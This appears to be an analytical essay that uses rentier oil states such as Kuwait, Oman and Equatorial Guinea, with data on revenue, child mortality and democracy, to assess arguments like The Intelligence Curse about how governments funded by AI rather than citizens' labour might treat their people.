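# Rentier states as evidence on how regimes that do not need their citizens' labour treat them

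## What a rentier state is and why writers on AI use the comparison

A rentier state relies largely on rent from abroad, most of which goes straight to the government. The usual examples are Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Venezuela, which sell oil or gas. Most governments need a population that works because they depend on taxing what people earn and make. The government of an oil state needs an oil field, a port and a fairly small number of people who know how to run them, who may well be foreigners.

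Political scientists have argued for half a century about how a state's reliance on rents affects its citizens. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have asked how an AI-funded regime would treat its citizens. Such a regime's income, administration and armed force would come mainly from AI and hardly at all from its citizens' work. No such government exists yet, and these writers regard rentier states as the closest existing equivalent.

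### Rent, and states that live on it

In economics, rent is income from owning or controlling something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and ship and sells for $70. The remaining $60 is rent, and if the world price rises to $90, the rent rises by $20 without anyone in the oil country working harder. Adam Smith distinguished rent from other incomes on this basis, arguing that high wages and profits cause high prices, while high prices cause high rent.

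The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the rentier state its modern definition in 1970, in a study of Iran. The definition covers countries that regularly receive substantial external rent, meaning payments by foreign individuals, companies or governments to individuals, companies or governments of the receiving country. External rent includes oil revenues, the fees ships pay to pass through the Suez Canal, and payments for letting a pipeline cross a country's territory. Mahdavy argued that oil royalties do more than compensate a country for using up its oil, because monopoly and price fixing pushed the profits well above that level.

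This definition doesn't specify who in the country receives the money. The Egyptian economist Beblawi (1987) did so in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, which gives a rentier state four characteristics. First, rent predominates in the economy, which is a matter of judgment, since every economy contains some. Second, the rent comes from abroad. Landlords who live on domestic tenants depend on those tenants to produce something, whereas external rent can sustain a country without strong domestic production. Third, only a few people generate the rent, while the majority distribute or spend it. This excludes a country that lives on tourism if most of its population is involved in earning the money, even though foreigners provide that money and the beaches are natural. Fourth, the government is the principal recipient of the rent.

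The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all of these conditions easily. By Beblawi's figures, oil brought in more than 90 percent of their budget revenue and at least 95 percent of their exports, but employed no more than 2 or 3 percent of the labour force. The last figure matters most for the comparison with AI, because it means that most people's work had little to do with where the country's income came from.

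Malik (2017) argues that the literature on the Arab world overstates the role of oil, and would use a broader definition of rents that also includes aid, remittances and the gains that governments create by manipulating the economy. This may well be right for explaining underdevelopment. But remittances go to households, and a country where many households have their own foreign income is nearly the opposite of one where the ruler controls the money. The narrower definition is therefore better for studying how rulers treat people whose labour they do not need.

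### One budget

Kuwait's budget illustrates the definition. In the fiscal year to March 2025, the government took in 22.06 billion dinars (about $72 billion), of which 19.36 billion came from oil, according to the Union of Arab Chambers' *Kuwait’s Budget Records Deficit of 1.05 Billion Dinars for FY 2024–2025* (2025). Taxes and fees came to 606 million dinars, which was under 3 percent of revenue and enough to cover less than ten days of government spending.

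The following year oil revenue fell by 30 percent. The finance ministry's final account, which appears in Kuwait News' *المالية* (2026), allows a comparison:

| Billion dinars | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 22.06 | 16.45 |
| Oil revenue | 19.36 | 13.6 |
| Oil as share of revenue | 88% | 83% |
| Non-oil revenue | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Spending | 23.11 | 23.6 |
| Deficit | 1.05 | 7.14 |

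Kuwait's revenue fell by a quarter in a year, yet its spending rose by 2 percent and its non-oil revenue grew by less than 0.2 billion dinars. A government that lived on taxes would soon have responded to such a loss by taxing its people more or spending less on them. Oil's share of Kuwait's revenue fell only because oil earned less, not because citizens had begun to fund the state.

The government could afford this because it has saved a great deal of past oil money. The IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) estimates that the Kuwait Investment Authority, the state's investment fund, held assets worth 640 percent of GDP at the end of 2025, or roughly a trillion dollars. The ministry's headline figure for the year to March 2025 is a small deficit, but it leaves out the fund's income. When the IMF includes that income, the result is a surplus of 27.7 percent of GDP. IMF staff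 still advise Kuwait, which taxes lightly, to introduce a 5 percent value-added tax and extend its 15 percent company tax to all domestic companies.

Salaries and subsidies took 19.2 billion of the 23.6 billion dinars Kuwait spent in the latest accounts, or 81.5 percent. The state, in the IMF's words, "employs nearly all Kuwaitis". Al Majalla's *Kuwait's budget deficit shrinks without public spending cuts* reports that government agencies hire thousands more each year because the private sector offers few suitable jobs. Many of these employees do useful work, but a government job is also the main way oil money reaches a Kuwaiti household, and it would still serve that purpose if the work were useless. Beblawi remarked that Gulf civil servants in the 1980s usually saw their main duty as being available in their offices during working hours.

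### Taxing and distributing

The political economist Giacomo Luciani, who edited the book in which Beblawi's essay first appeared, distinguished productive states from allocative ones. A productive state gets its income by taxing the domestic economy, so it has a reason to help that economy grow. An allocative state gets its income from abroad, and its main economic role is deciding who gets what. Beblawi called its budget a "one-sided document", a list of promises to spend with virtually nothing that citizens must pay.

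Citizens' political influence is supposed to depend on what they can withhold from the government. Taxpayers can bargain over what they pay, and "no taxation without representation" describes one such bargain. If citizens pay no taxes, they have less to bargain with and, on this theory, less cause to complain. The ruler also has money for co-optation, which means buying political support or quiet with benefits.

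In the 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the government buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to the market, to give them a stake in the new state. Qatar and the Emirates later adopted the same system. These purchases co-opted a few families, but the Gulf governments went on to give most of the population income support and free or nearly free health care and schooling, which may be called broad provision. During Kuwait's stock market boom, citizenship itself became an asset with a price. The government allotted every citizen shares in new companies, and those who did not want theirs sold the right to them, using their citizenship certificates as proof of title.

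This account is persuasive as description but weaker as evidence about causes. Beblawi treats the link between taxation and democracy as well known and does not test it. He also observes that the Gulf states had a long tribal tradition of buying loyalty before they had oil. Description alone cannot establish whether oil money made these governments the way they are or only funded the way they already governed.

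### The argument about AI

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, made rentier states central to an argument about AI. Its title adapts the resource curse, the claim that natural resource wealth tends to harm a country's economy, politics or peace. The intelligence curse is the corresponding loss of incentives to invest in people once AI replaces their labour.

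1. States and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in revenue, and people can affect who holds power, whether by voting or by credibly threatening revolt.
2. In a diversified economy the first reason accounts for a good deal. Schools, roads, honest courts and safety nets make people more productive, and the state recovers the cost in taxes. People who earn money also gain the means to press for more.
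3. AI that does most jobs better and more cheaply than people do removes that return. Revenue then comes from the companies that build or use AI, and a school no longer pays for itself.
4. The same technology may remove the second reason, since a government with advanced surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could detect most threats early and defeat the rest.
5. States that have lost the first reason already exist. They are the rentier states, and many of them have left most of their people poor.

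Only the last step draws on a historical record, so much of the argument depends on that record. Among the earlier steps, the record provides a lot of evidence about step 3 but much less about step 4, because oil frees a ruler from needing taxpayers but not from needing soldiers, policemen and clerks.

Drago and Laine write that powerful actors "won't invest" in people. They expect the effect to be worse than that of oil, because AI keeps improving, does not run out, and replaces people in the army and the bureaucracy as well as in the economy. They say the curse is taking hold when corporate taxes begin to supply a share of rich states' revenue similar to the share oil supplies in Norway (about 30 percent) or Saudi Arabia (about 75 percent). In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue.

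They accept that states can escape. Norway had a strong democracy and a capable bureaucracy before it found oil, and other states may diversify their economies so that people's work counts again. They also concede that threats of revolt have pushed some autocrats, including Oman's, to build welfare states. But they doubt this would help under AI, because rulers would still have an incentive to neglect people and could go back on concessions, and a state equipped with AI would have less to fear from revolt. They conclude that autocracies with labour-replacing AI will succumb and that democracy is probably necessary for escape.

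*The Intelligence Curse* draws a stronger conclusion than its evidence supports. Its leading example of the resource curse is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where nearly three quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day. But untapped minerals bring in no income, and Congo has been through decades of war, so its poverty is weak evidence of what a government does with a large and steady income from outside. The essay's forecast depends on how often rentier states turn out well, but the essay says only that they produce large safety nets "occasionally" and abject poverty "in many cases", without counting either.

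*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the comparison. Its subject is the slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states as AI takes over the work that keeps them going. It argues that states have served people partly because they depended on them for labour, taxes and military service. It uses rentier states to illustrate what happens when that dependence weakens: citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. The paper infers that states living on AI "might" become less responsive to their citizens. Its summary is firmer and says that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits "will have little incentive" to ensure that citizens have representation. The argument does not require rentier states to be a close model, and the paper does not measure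 how such states behave.

The two works also predict different things. Drago and Laine mainly predict material neglect, in which people have no schools or incomes and nobody is obliged to help them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people grow richer, perhaps on a universal basic income, but lose any say in what the economy and the state are for. They add that redistribution could worsen this loss of influence, because the state gains leverage over people who live on its support. Evidence that a rentier state provides well for its citizens, such as secure salaries in Kuwait or a record of good hospitals, therefore counts against a general prediction of neglect but is consistent with people being comfortable and having little power.

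### Generosity and neglect

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes at length, observe the same split in academic work on oil states, where theories make sharply opposed predictions. Rentier state theory, following Beblawi and Luciani, predicts that rulers with oil will pacify the whole population with generous welfare. Formal models, which work out mathematically what a self-interested ruler would do, mostly predict that a small elite will keep the money and leave everyone else to support themselves.

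Some rentier states have provided for their citizens and others have neglected them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each drew a little over $8,000 a head per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. By 2010 child mortality was 9 per thousand live births in Oman and 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Any theory that predicts only generosity or only neglect has to explain the other case. Eibl and Hertog expect neglect, other things being equal, and look for the special conditions that overcome it. Drago and Laine are right to cite them in support, but this expectation is a premise about rulers' motives rather than a count of how oil states have behaved.

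Knowing that an AI-funded regime would not need its citizens' work is not enough to predict how it would treat them. A forecaster first has to choose which states to compare, because a list that includes Norway, where oil supplies under a third of revenue, will give a different answer from a list of states like Kuwait. The next step is to establish whether outside income changes how governments behave or whether oil tends to turn up in places that were already badly governed. Even a well-established average effect would not explain why Oman and Equatorial Guinea differ. Possible explanations include threats of revolt, institutions older than the oil, and rules about who counts as a citizen. The forecaster then has to ask which of those explanations would still hold if the money came from AI and machines did the policing. A forecast for a particular regime comes last, since it needs both a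 starting estimate from the record and some reason for moving away from it.

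## Choosing the states to compare and measuring what they need from their people

Whether Norway counts as a rentier state depends on the measure. *The Intelligence Curse* groups it with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that get most of their earnings from resources, although by the essay's figure oil supplies only about 30 percent of Norwegian state revenue. Mining supplies about a third of state revenue in the Democratic Republic of Congo, so the two countries look similar on this measure. They are far apart when measured per person, as Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each of its people.

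### Measures of dependence on rent

In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) counts dozens of definitions of natural resources in the previous two decades of research. Each combines a type of resource, something to count about it (production, rents, exports, government revenue) and something to divide by, such as GDP, total exports, total revenue or population. Ross warns that with so many options, researchers can easily choose a measure that produces a given result. The type of resource is the easiest choice, because only petroleum is consistently associated with less democracy and worse institutions. A comparison of governments is therefore best limited to oil and gas.

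Ross uses Nigeria and the United States to show how much the choice of measure matters. The United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria, but Americans were rich enough to consume all of it at home, while Nigeria exported. Researchers who measure oil exports as a share of GDP therefore count Nigeria as dependent on oil and leave out the United States, while those who measure production per person rank the United States higher. Poverty also biases the export measure, because poor countries burn little fuel and so export more of what they pump. Since poverty also makes violent conflict more likely, a correlation between oil exports and conflict may reflect only poverty.

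Any measure based on a share of GDP has a similar fault. When a war destroys a country's farms and factories, oil's share rises even though the country pumps no more than before.

The share of government revenue that comes from oil is the measure closest to the idea of a rentier state, because it shows how little a government relies on its taxpayers. It is also among the hardest figures to obtain. Governments collect oil money as royalties, company taxes, signing bonuses, payments in kind and the profits of state companies, and some of it never reaches a central account. They can hide more by understating the value of the fuel they sell at home. The share also depends partly on policy. Kuwait's would fall if the government adopted the value-added tax that the IMF recommends, so a high share shows that a government does not tax its people much, but not whether it could.

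Rent per person instead measures how much the government could afford to spend on each resident. It does not rise merely because the rest of the economy is poor. But because it divides by all residents, including foreign workers, it understates what a Gulf government has available for each citizen.

A forecaster needs both figures. The revenue share indicates how little a ruler needs taxpayers, and the amount per person indicates how much the ruler could give them. A government with a high share but a small amount per person may leave its people poor because it has little to hand out. An AI-funded regime, as Drago and Laine imagine it, would be high on both measures, so the Gulf monarchies and Equatorial Guinea are closer comparisons than Norway or Congo.

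### What to compare oil states with

Most statistical studies of oil and welfare control for GDP per person, so they compare oil states with other countries at the same level of GDP. The majority find that resource rents go with worse results, including lower spending on health and education, higher child mortality and lower secondary school enrolment. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, cite earlier work by Herb and Paine to explain why this design makes oil states look worse than they are. Oil itself raises GDP, sometimes drastically, so the studies compare oil states with countries that reached the same GDP without oil, and such countries generally have healthy and well-schooled populations. The proper comparison would be with the same country without its oil, which nobody can observe but which would probably be much poorer. The few studies that control only for conditions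 before the oil find that resources improve human development.

The choice of comparison matters a great deal for Equatorial Guinea, whose record on child mortality looks ordinary for the region but dreadful given what its income could have bought. UN IGME's *UNIGME Child Mortality Report 2025* (2026) estimates that 68.0 children per thousand live births died there before the age of five in 2024, compared with 64.8 in Cameroon, a neighbour with far less oil per person. In 1990 the figures were 176.7 and 137.4, so Equatorial Guinea has been catching up.

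Both judgments are right, because one concerns whether oil made people worse off and the other whether rulers shared what they had. *The Intelligence Curse* conflates these questions when it defines the resource curse as doing worse than "economically diverse peers", because it does not say whether peers are countries with the same income or the same starting point. For an AI-funded regime, the second question probably matters more, because the forecast already assumes a large income and the dispute is about who would get it. But evidence that rulers kept most of the money does not show that their people became poorer than they would have been without it.

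### Five things a state may need from its people

Drago and Laine give two reasons for looking after people, revenue and power. Dividing these into five needs makes it easier to see which of those needs oil removes.

Revenue here means taxes and fees the government could not do without. Productive work means labour that generates the country's income, whether or not the government taxes it. A state oil company that relies on local engineers needs their work even if they pay no tax. Every ruler needs soldiers, police and some administrators, so the measure is whether they must come from the country's own people. Consent means enough support, or at least enough quiet, to keep an election or a revolt from bringing the government down.

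The scores below are judgments, and rough ones.

| Need for citizens' | Revenue | Productive work | Soldiers and police | Administrators | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | High | High | High | High | High |
| Saudi Arabia | Low | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Oman | Low | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Equatorial Guinea | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Venezuela | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |

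Norway is the simplest case. Most of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, it conscripts its young people, and voters regularly replace the government, as Freedom House's *Norway* (2026) records. The state's need for its people is high on every measure, which is a good reason to be wary of using Norway as a precedent for a regime that needs nothing from its people.

Saudi Arabia and Oman need little tax or productive work from citizens, partly because foreigners do so much of the work, but they staff large armed forces and ministries. Citizens can't vote the ruler out in either country, but the rulers have had reason to worry about losing the population's acquiescence. According to Eibl and Hertog, every Arabian oil state eventually faced a movement that sought to overthrow its government. Both states therefore get a medium score for consent.

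Eibl and Hertog describe Equatorial Guinea's state outside the security services as "embryonic", with the president's small entourage monopolising the rents. Such a regime needs little beyond some loyal armed men. Of the five, it most closely resembles an AI-funded regime, though even this regime has to keep those men loyal.

Venezuela is the hardest to score. Its oil industry has shrunk, so the government depends more on other income. Freedom House reports contested elections and intensified repression there in 2025. A government that can disregard an election result needs less consent than Norway's does, but the repression suggests that it still needs some.

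The columns for administrators and consent are the most prone to error. The size of the public payroll is a poor guide to need, because a state like Kuwait also uses government jobs to hand out oil money. Equatorial Guinea needs few teachers and nurses because it runs few services, so its low score for administrators is partly a result of neglect. Using that score to explain the neglect would be circular. To avoid this, a forecaster should score a regime's needs when the money starts to arrive, before anyone has decided how to spend it.

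### The five countries in figures

| | Rent per person | Rent share of government revenue | Deaths under five per 1,000 live births, 2024 | Schooling | Freedom score (0–100), 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | – | about 30% | – | adults average 13.1 years | 99 |
| Saudi Arabia | – | about 75% | 6.6 (2019) | – | 9 |
| Oman | just over $8,000 a year (1995–2014) | – | 10.3 | 98% of primary-age children attend | 24 |
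| Equatorial Guinea | just over $8,000 a year (1995–2014) | – | 68.0 | no attendance figures | 5 |
| Venezuela | – | – | 24.2 | – | 13 |

A dash marks a missing figure. The rents per person are Eibl and Hertog's averages from a dataset by Ross, and the revenue shares are round numbers from *The Intelligence Curse*. These figures are too few and too old to rank the five states by dependence, and oil prices can move a revenue share by several points in a year.

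The mortality figures come from UNICEF's *Oman*, *Equatorial Guinea* and *Venezuela (Bolivarian Republic of)*, with an older figure from the statistical page *Saudi Arabia*. They are less exact than they look. According to UN IGME, the latest high-quality observation behind a national estimate is on average 4.5 years old, and 6.5 years old in sub-Saharan Africa. The 90 percent uncertainty interval for Equatorial Guinea in 2024 runs from 35.0 to 128.1. Venezuela's estimate rose from 17.1 in 2009 to 24.2 in 2016 and has not changed since, which suggests that nobody has supplied new data. A mortality figure is hardly necessary to place Norway, which has a life expectancy of 83.3 years according to UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025).

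Norway's schooling entry measures how long adults spent in education, while Oman's measures how many young children are in school now. UNICEF has no attendance, completion or literacy rate for Equatorial Guinea. This gap proves little about the country's schools, but a government keen to educate its people would presumably want to know how many were attending.

The last column uses the 2026 scores in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*, which combine up to 40 points for political rights with up to 60 for civil liberties. The scores indicate whether people can remove their rulers by voting but not how much the rulers fear a revolt, so they capture only part of the need for consent.

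### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

The table contains one matched pair, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar rents and very different child mortality. Eibl and Hertog report that between 1971 and 2010 child mortality fell from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand live births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *The Intelligence Curse* repeats these numbers.

The two series measure different things. Eibl and Hertog label the Omani series "child mortality" and the Equatoguinean one "infant mortality", but the numbers fit the opposite labels. Infant mortality counts deaths before the first birthday, while under-five mortality also counts deaths between then and the age of five, so it is always at least as high. FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, republishes the World Bank's infant series. Its *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman* has 156.9 in 1971 and 9.5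 in 2010, close to the paper's 159 and 9. Its *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea* has only 75.1 in 2010, whereas UNICEF's under-five rate for that year is 109.4. That infant series starts in 1982, too late to check the paper's figure of 263 for 1971. But IndexMundi's *Equatorial Guinea*, which reproduces UN estimates, has an under-five rate of 200.4 and an infant rate of 129.1 in 1982, so 263 eleven years earlier makes sense only as an under-five rate.

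| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | Oman | Equatorial Guinea | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As usually quoted | 9 | 109 | 12 |
| Infant mortality | 9.5 | 75.1 | 8 |
| Under-five mortality | 11.7 | 109.4 | 9 |

Correcting the mistake reduces the gap from twelvefold to eight- or ninefold. By 2024 the under-five gap had narrowed to between six and seven times. The contrast remains, but any comparison of the pair should use the same indicator for both.

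A larger difficulty is that Oman achieved most of its improvement before 1995, when the period of matching rents begins. Its infant mortality fell from 156.9 in 1971 to 19.6 in 1995, when Equatorial Guinea's was still 115.9. Between 1995 and 2014 the rate fell by 54 percent in Oman and 43 percent in Equatorial Guinea, which is not a large difference. The pair therefore does not show two governments diverging after starting from the same point and receiving the same rents.

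A fairer comparison starts both countries at a similar level of infant mortality. Oman's rate fell from 118.6 in 1976 to 19.6 nineteen years later, a drop of 83 percent. Equatorial Guinea's fell from 115.9 in 1995 to 65.5 nineteen years later, a drop of only 43 percent, even though vaccines were better and drugs cheaper by then. Oman's rents per person in the earlier period may have differed from the $8,000 of the later one, but this comparison is still better evidence of neglect than the one usually quoted.

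Oman also does better on UNICEF's other indicators. In Oman 99 percent of infants receive the third dose of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, compared with 78 percent in Equatorial Guinea. For the second dose of measles vaccine, coverage is 99 percent in Oman and 53 percent in Equatorial Guinea. In Oman 99 percent of people have at least basic sanitation, compared with 66 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Oman has registered the births of all its young children, while Equatorial Guinea has registered 54 percent. A state with $8,000 a head in rent can easily afford all of this, so the explanation has to lie in what the two rulers wanted or feared. Eibl and Hertog trace Oman's turn to welfare to a revolt.

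### Provision and freedom among oil autocracies

If two autocracies with similar rents can differ so much, autocratic oil states in general may have similar politics but differ in how they provide for their people. The following twelve oil and gas exporters, all of which Freedom House rates Not Free, allow a simple test of this. The mortality figures are for 2024, except Saudi Arabia's.

| | Deaths under five per 1,000 live births | Freedom score |
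|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 6.6 | 9 |
| Bahrain | 8.8 | 12 |
| Brunei | 9.9 | 27 |
| Oman | 10.3 | 24 |
| Azerbaijan | 17.9 | 6 |
| Algeria | 21.6 | 31 |
| Venezuela | 24.2 | 13 |
| Gabon | 32.6 | 25 |
| Republic of the Congo | 39.1 | 17 |
| Angola | 49.0 | 28 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 68.0 | 5 |
| Chad | 97.3 | 15 |

Provision varies more than freedom across the listed states. Child mortality varies about fifteenfold, while the freedom scores all lie between 5 and 31 out of 100. Adding other oil autocracies would barely widen that range, since Kuwait scores 30, Qatar 25, the United Arab Emirates 18 and Turkmenistan 1.

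Much of that result comes from the selection, however. A country with a freedom score of 70 could not appear on a list of autocracies, so the list itself limits the spread of scores. Adding Norway would stretch the range to 99. The relation between freedom scores and child mortality is more informative, because the selection does not settle it in advance. Within this group the two are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.08, where zero would mean no relation. Median child mortality is 27 in the six freer states and 21 in the six less free.

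Money and region plainly do matter. Chad has far less oil income per person than Brunei. Seven of the twelve states already meet the UN's 2030 target of an under-five mortality rate no higher than 25 per 1,000 live births. The five that do not are all in sub-Saharan Africa, where many countries without much oil also have high mortality. Gabon and the Republic of the Congo have lower rates than Cameroon, the Central African Republic or the Democratic Republic of Congo. The five states are therefore not independent evidence of how oil affects a ruler's motives.

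### Quoting one tail

Rentier states' records vary so widely that a writer can support almost any forecast by choosing examples from one end of the range. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a tax on AI use, charged on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. To show what happens when a state stops depending on its citizens' labour, they name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and state that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty".

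The claim that most citizens live in abject poverty is wrong for Oman and Saudi Arabia. If it were true of Oman, the country would not have 99 percent youth literacy, near-universal vaccination and sanitation, and under-five mortality of about 1 percent. UNICEF's *Data Factsheet* (2024) on Saudi Arabia classes it as a high-income economy that cut child mortality by nearly 70 percent between 2000 and 2022. Child mortality is not a measure of income, though, and both countries have poor people. The claim fits Venezuela better, but mortality there was falling until about 2009, so it is a case of decline rather than permanent neglect. Eibl and Hertog write that the vast majority live in abject poverty in Equatorial Guinea, and they use Oman as the contrast.

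Citing only Oman and Norway to prove that rentier states look after people would be the same mistake in the opposite direction. Dropping the sentence would do little harm to Irwin and colleagues' case for the tax, which depends on governments' incentives and requires only that some rentier states have neglected their people. But a forecaster who took the sentence at face value would start out nearly certain that an AI-funded regime will leave most people destitute, even though only five of the twelve autocracies miss even the UN's target for child survival.

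## What oil income does to dictatorship on average, when it rises and when it falls

The claim that oil is bad for democracy can mean that oil turns democracies into dictatorships, that it keeps existing dictatorships in power longer, or that it makes them harsher. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that researchers count evidence for these different claims as support for one "political resource curse", which makes the field look more united than it is. A forecaster needs to keep the claims apart, because the first is relevant to whether income from AI would endanger a democracy, while the other two matter more for a country that is already a dictatorship.

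### Oil and the survival of democracies

Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied democracies and dictatorships in a single statistical model. Their data cover 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and include 121 changes from dictatorship to democracy and 72 the other way. The model estimates a country's chance of being democratic in a given year from its regime the year before and its resource income as a share of GDP, controlling for growth, income per person and civil war. Greater dependence on resources reduced a dictatorship's chance of becoming democratic but made no measurable difference to whether a democracy survived.

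Ross finds that researchers disagree about how oil affects democracies. Some report that oil helps democracies survive, others find no effect, and a few find that it protects rich democracies with strong institutions but endangers poorer ones.

Studies of oil discoveries are closer to Wiens and colleagues' result. According to the summary in Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent's *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (2016), Kevin Tsui found that, among countries that had been undemocratic some forty years earlier, those that made major discoveries ended up about 10 percentage points below the general trend towards democracy. Discoveries made no difference to countries that had already been somewhat democratic. *Oil discoveries and democracy* compares countries' levels of democracy with an estimate of what they would have been without their peak in discoveries. Democracy was on average 8 percent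 lower than that estimate, but India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change.

These results give little reason to expect outside income alone to end an established democracy, but they come from democracies that depended only moderately on rent. In Wiens and colleagues' data, every country whose resource income averaged at least a quarter of GDP was a dictatorship. Nobody has observed a democracy that depended on rent as heavily as Saudi Arabia does, so any estimate for such a democracy is an extrapolation.

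### Oil and the survival of dictatorships

The evidence that oil prolongs dictatorship is much stronger. Scholars of the Middle East had long believed that it does, and in 2001 Ross published one of the early cross-country statistical tests of the idea. In the later review, Ross plots the 104 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960 or became independent under it afterwards. None with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic between 1960 and 2008.

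According to Ross, states with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but after 1979 the states without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, find the same break in a different dataset. The two groups democratised at almost exactly the same rate from 1940 to 1980, but after 1980 the countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 worth per person a year. When Andersen and Ross raise the threshold to $500, the ratio rises to five. The effect therefore seems larger where there is more oil, so a forecaster who quotes one ratio should also give its threshold.

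*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) is a meta-analysis that pools 246 estimates from 29 studies and examines why they differ. Overall, oil had a negative association with democracy, which Ahmadov calls "nontrivial" and Blanco and colleagues describe as small. The association was somewhat more negative in the Middle East and North Africa, and positive in Latin America. The estimates are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most researchers study the same countries over much the same years, and pooling would not correct any errors in those shared data.

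Wiens and colleagues' results suggest how large the effect might be. If a dictatorship has a 5 percent chance of becoming democratic in a given year, doubling its resource income as a share of GDP lowers that chance by 24 percent, to 3.8 percent, in a country with Egypt's modest dependence. In a highly dependent country such as Saudi Arabia, the chance falls by 72 percent, to 1.4 percent. Lasting increases have a larger effect than temporary ones, because a country that remains a dictatorship one year is more likely to be one the next. These figures are estimates from a model, not records of what happened in Egypt or Saudi Arabia, and they have the usual weakness of measures based on a share of GDP.

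Ross argues against the explanation that oil tends to be found in places that were already badly governed. Companies avoid investing in countries with undemocratic institutions and frequent conflict, so those countries explore less and extract more slowly. Rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries or the former Soviet Union. If oil had no political effect, troubled countries should therefore have less of it than others. This is a good answer to the concern that investment patterns explain the link between oil and dictatorship, but it does not address the possibility that some of the world's largest fields happened to lie under monarchies that would have lasted anyway.

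Oil may also help democracy indirectly by making countries richer. Michael Herb suggested in 2005 that this benefit might cancel the direct harm. Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad later estimated both effects and concluded that the harm was larger.

### Changes in oil income and levels of oil income

The most influential challenge came from Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that comparing Saudi Arabia with, say, Portugal cannot isolate the effect of oil, because the countries differ in so many other ways. They argued that it would be better to test whether each country became less democratic as its own resource income grew.

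Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800 and examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. They measured democracy with the Polity index, which scores how openly people compete for power and how far institutions constrain the head of government. In 8 of the 53 countries, resource income and democracy moved in opposite directions, as the resource curse predicts. They moved together in 19, and the remaining 26 showed no clear pattern. Regressions covering 163 countries up to 2006 produced no sign that resource income harmed democracy, and some suggested that it helped slightly.

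Andersen and Ross replied using the same data. They point out that comparing a country only with itself leaves no control group. The oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became far more democratic over the same years. If oil kept dictators in power while dictators without oil fell, one would expect this pattern.

Saudi Arabia shows why a study of changes can miss such an effect. Its democracy score between 1975 and 1978 was 0.013 on an index from 0 to 1, the lowest in a later sample of 36 oil producers. The country was receiving large amounts of oil money at the time, but its score had almost no room to fall. A regression that tests whether scores fall after income rises detects no effect there, even if the money prevented democracy from emerging.

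Andersen and Ross also reply that for most of the two centuries Haber and Menaldo study, the rulers of oil countries received little or no rent. No country produced any oil between 1800 and 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person. Until the 1970s a handful of Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

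Haber and Menaldo's own model gives oil a negative effect on democracy in the later years when Andersen and Ross let the effect differ before and after a break around 1980. The size of the effect is uncertain. A one-standard-deviation rise in oil income ($2,618 per person) lowers the 100-point Polity score over five years by 1 point if the break comes in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. Even with the later break, oil accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in oil producers' scores over time. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change, because they lack reliable data on when each government took control of its oil.

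Blanco and colleagues doubt that the reply succeeds. They studied 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008, leaving out countries such as Norway that were fully democratic throughout. They found no robust long-run effect of oil rent per person on the Polity index or on separate measures of political rights and civil liberties, even within the Middle East. They also reran Andersen and Ross's model on only the years after 1980. The effect was positive and statistically significant, when it should have been clearly negative if oil had become harmful to democracy by then.

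This result counts against Andersen and Ross, but perhaps less than it seems to. Both regressions adjust for each country's average. In the longer dataset, that average includes the decades before 1980, so the estimates can reflect oil states falling behind other countries around that time. In a dataset that begins in 1981, their later position is the baseline, so the estimates can reflect only what happened afterwards.

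The results also depend on which countries are included. Blanco and colleagues had to drop nine countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Libya, from their Polity analysis because those countries' scores never changed. Ross reports that Joseph Wright and colleagues found a similar problem in a critical part of Haber and Menaldo's work, which left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic. Studies of change over time often have to drop countries that never change, but the theory predicts dictatorships that don't end, so these studies leave out some of its best evidence.

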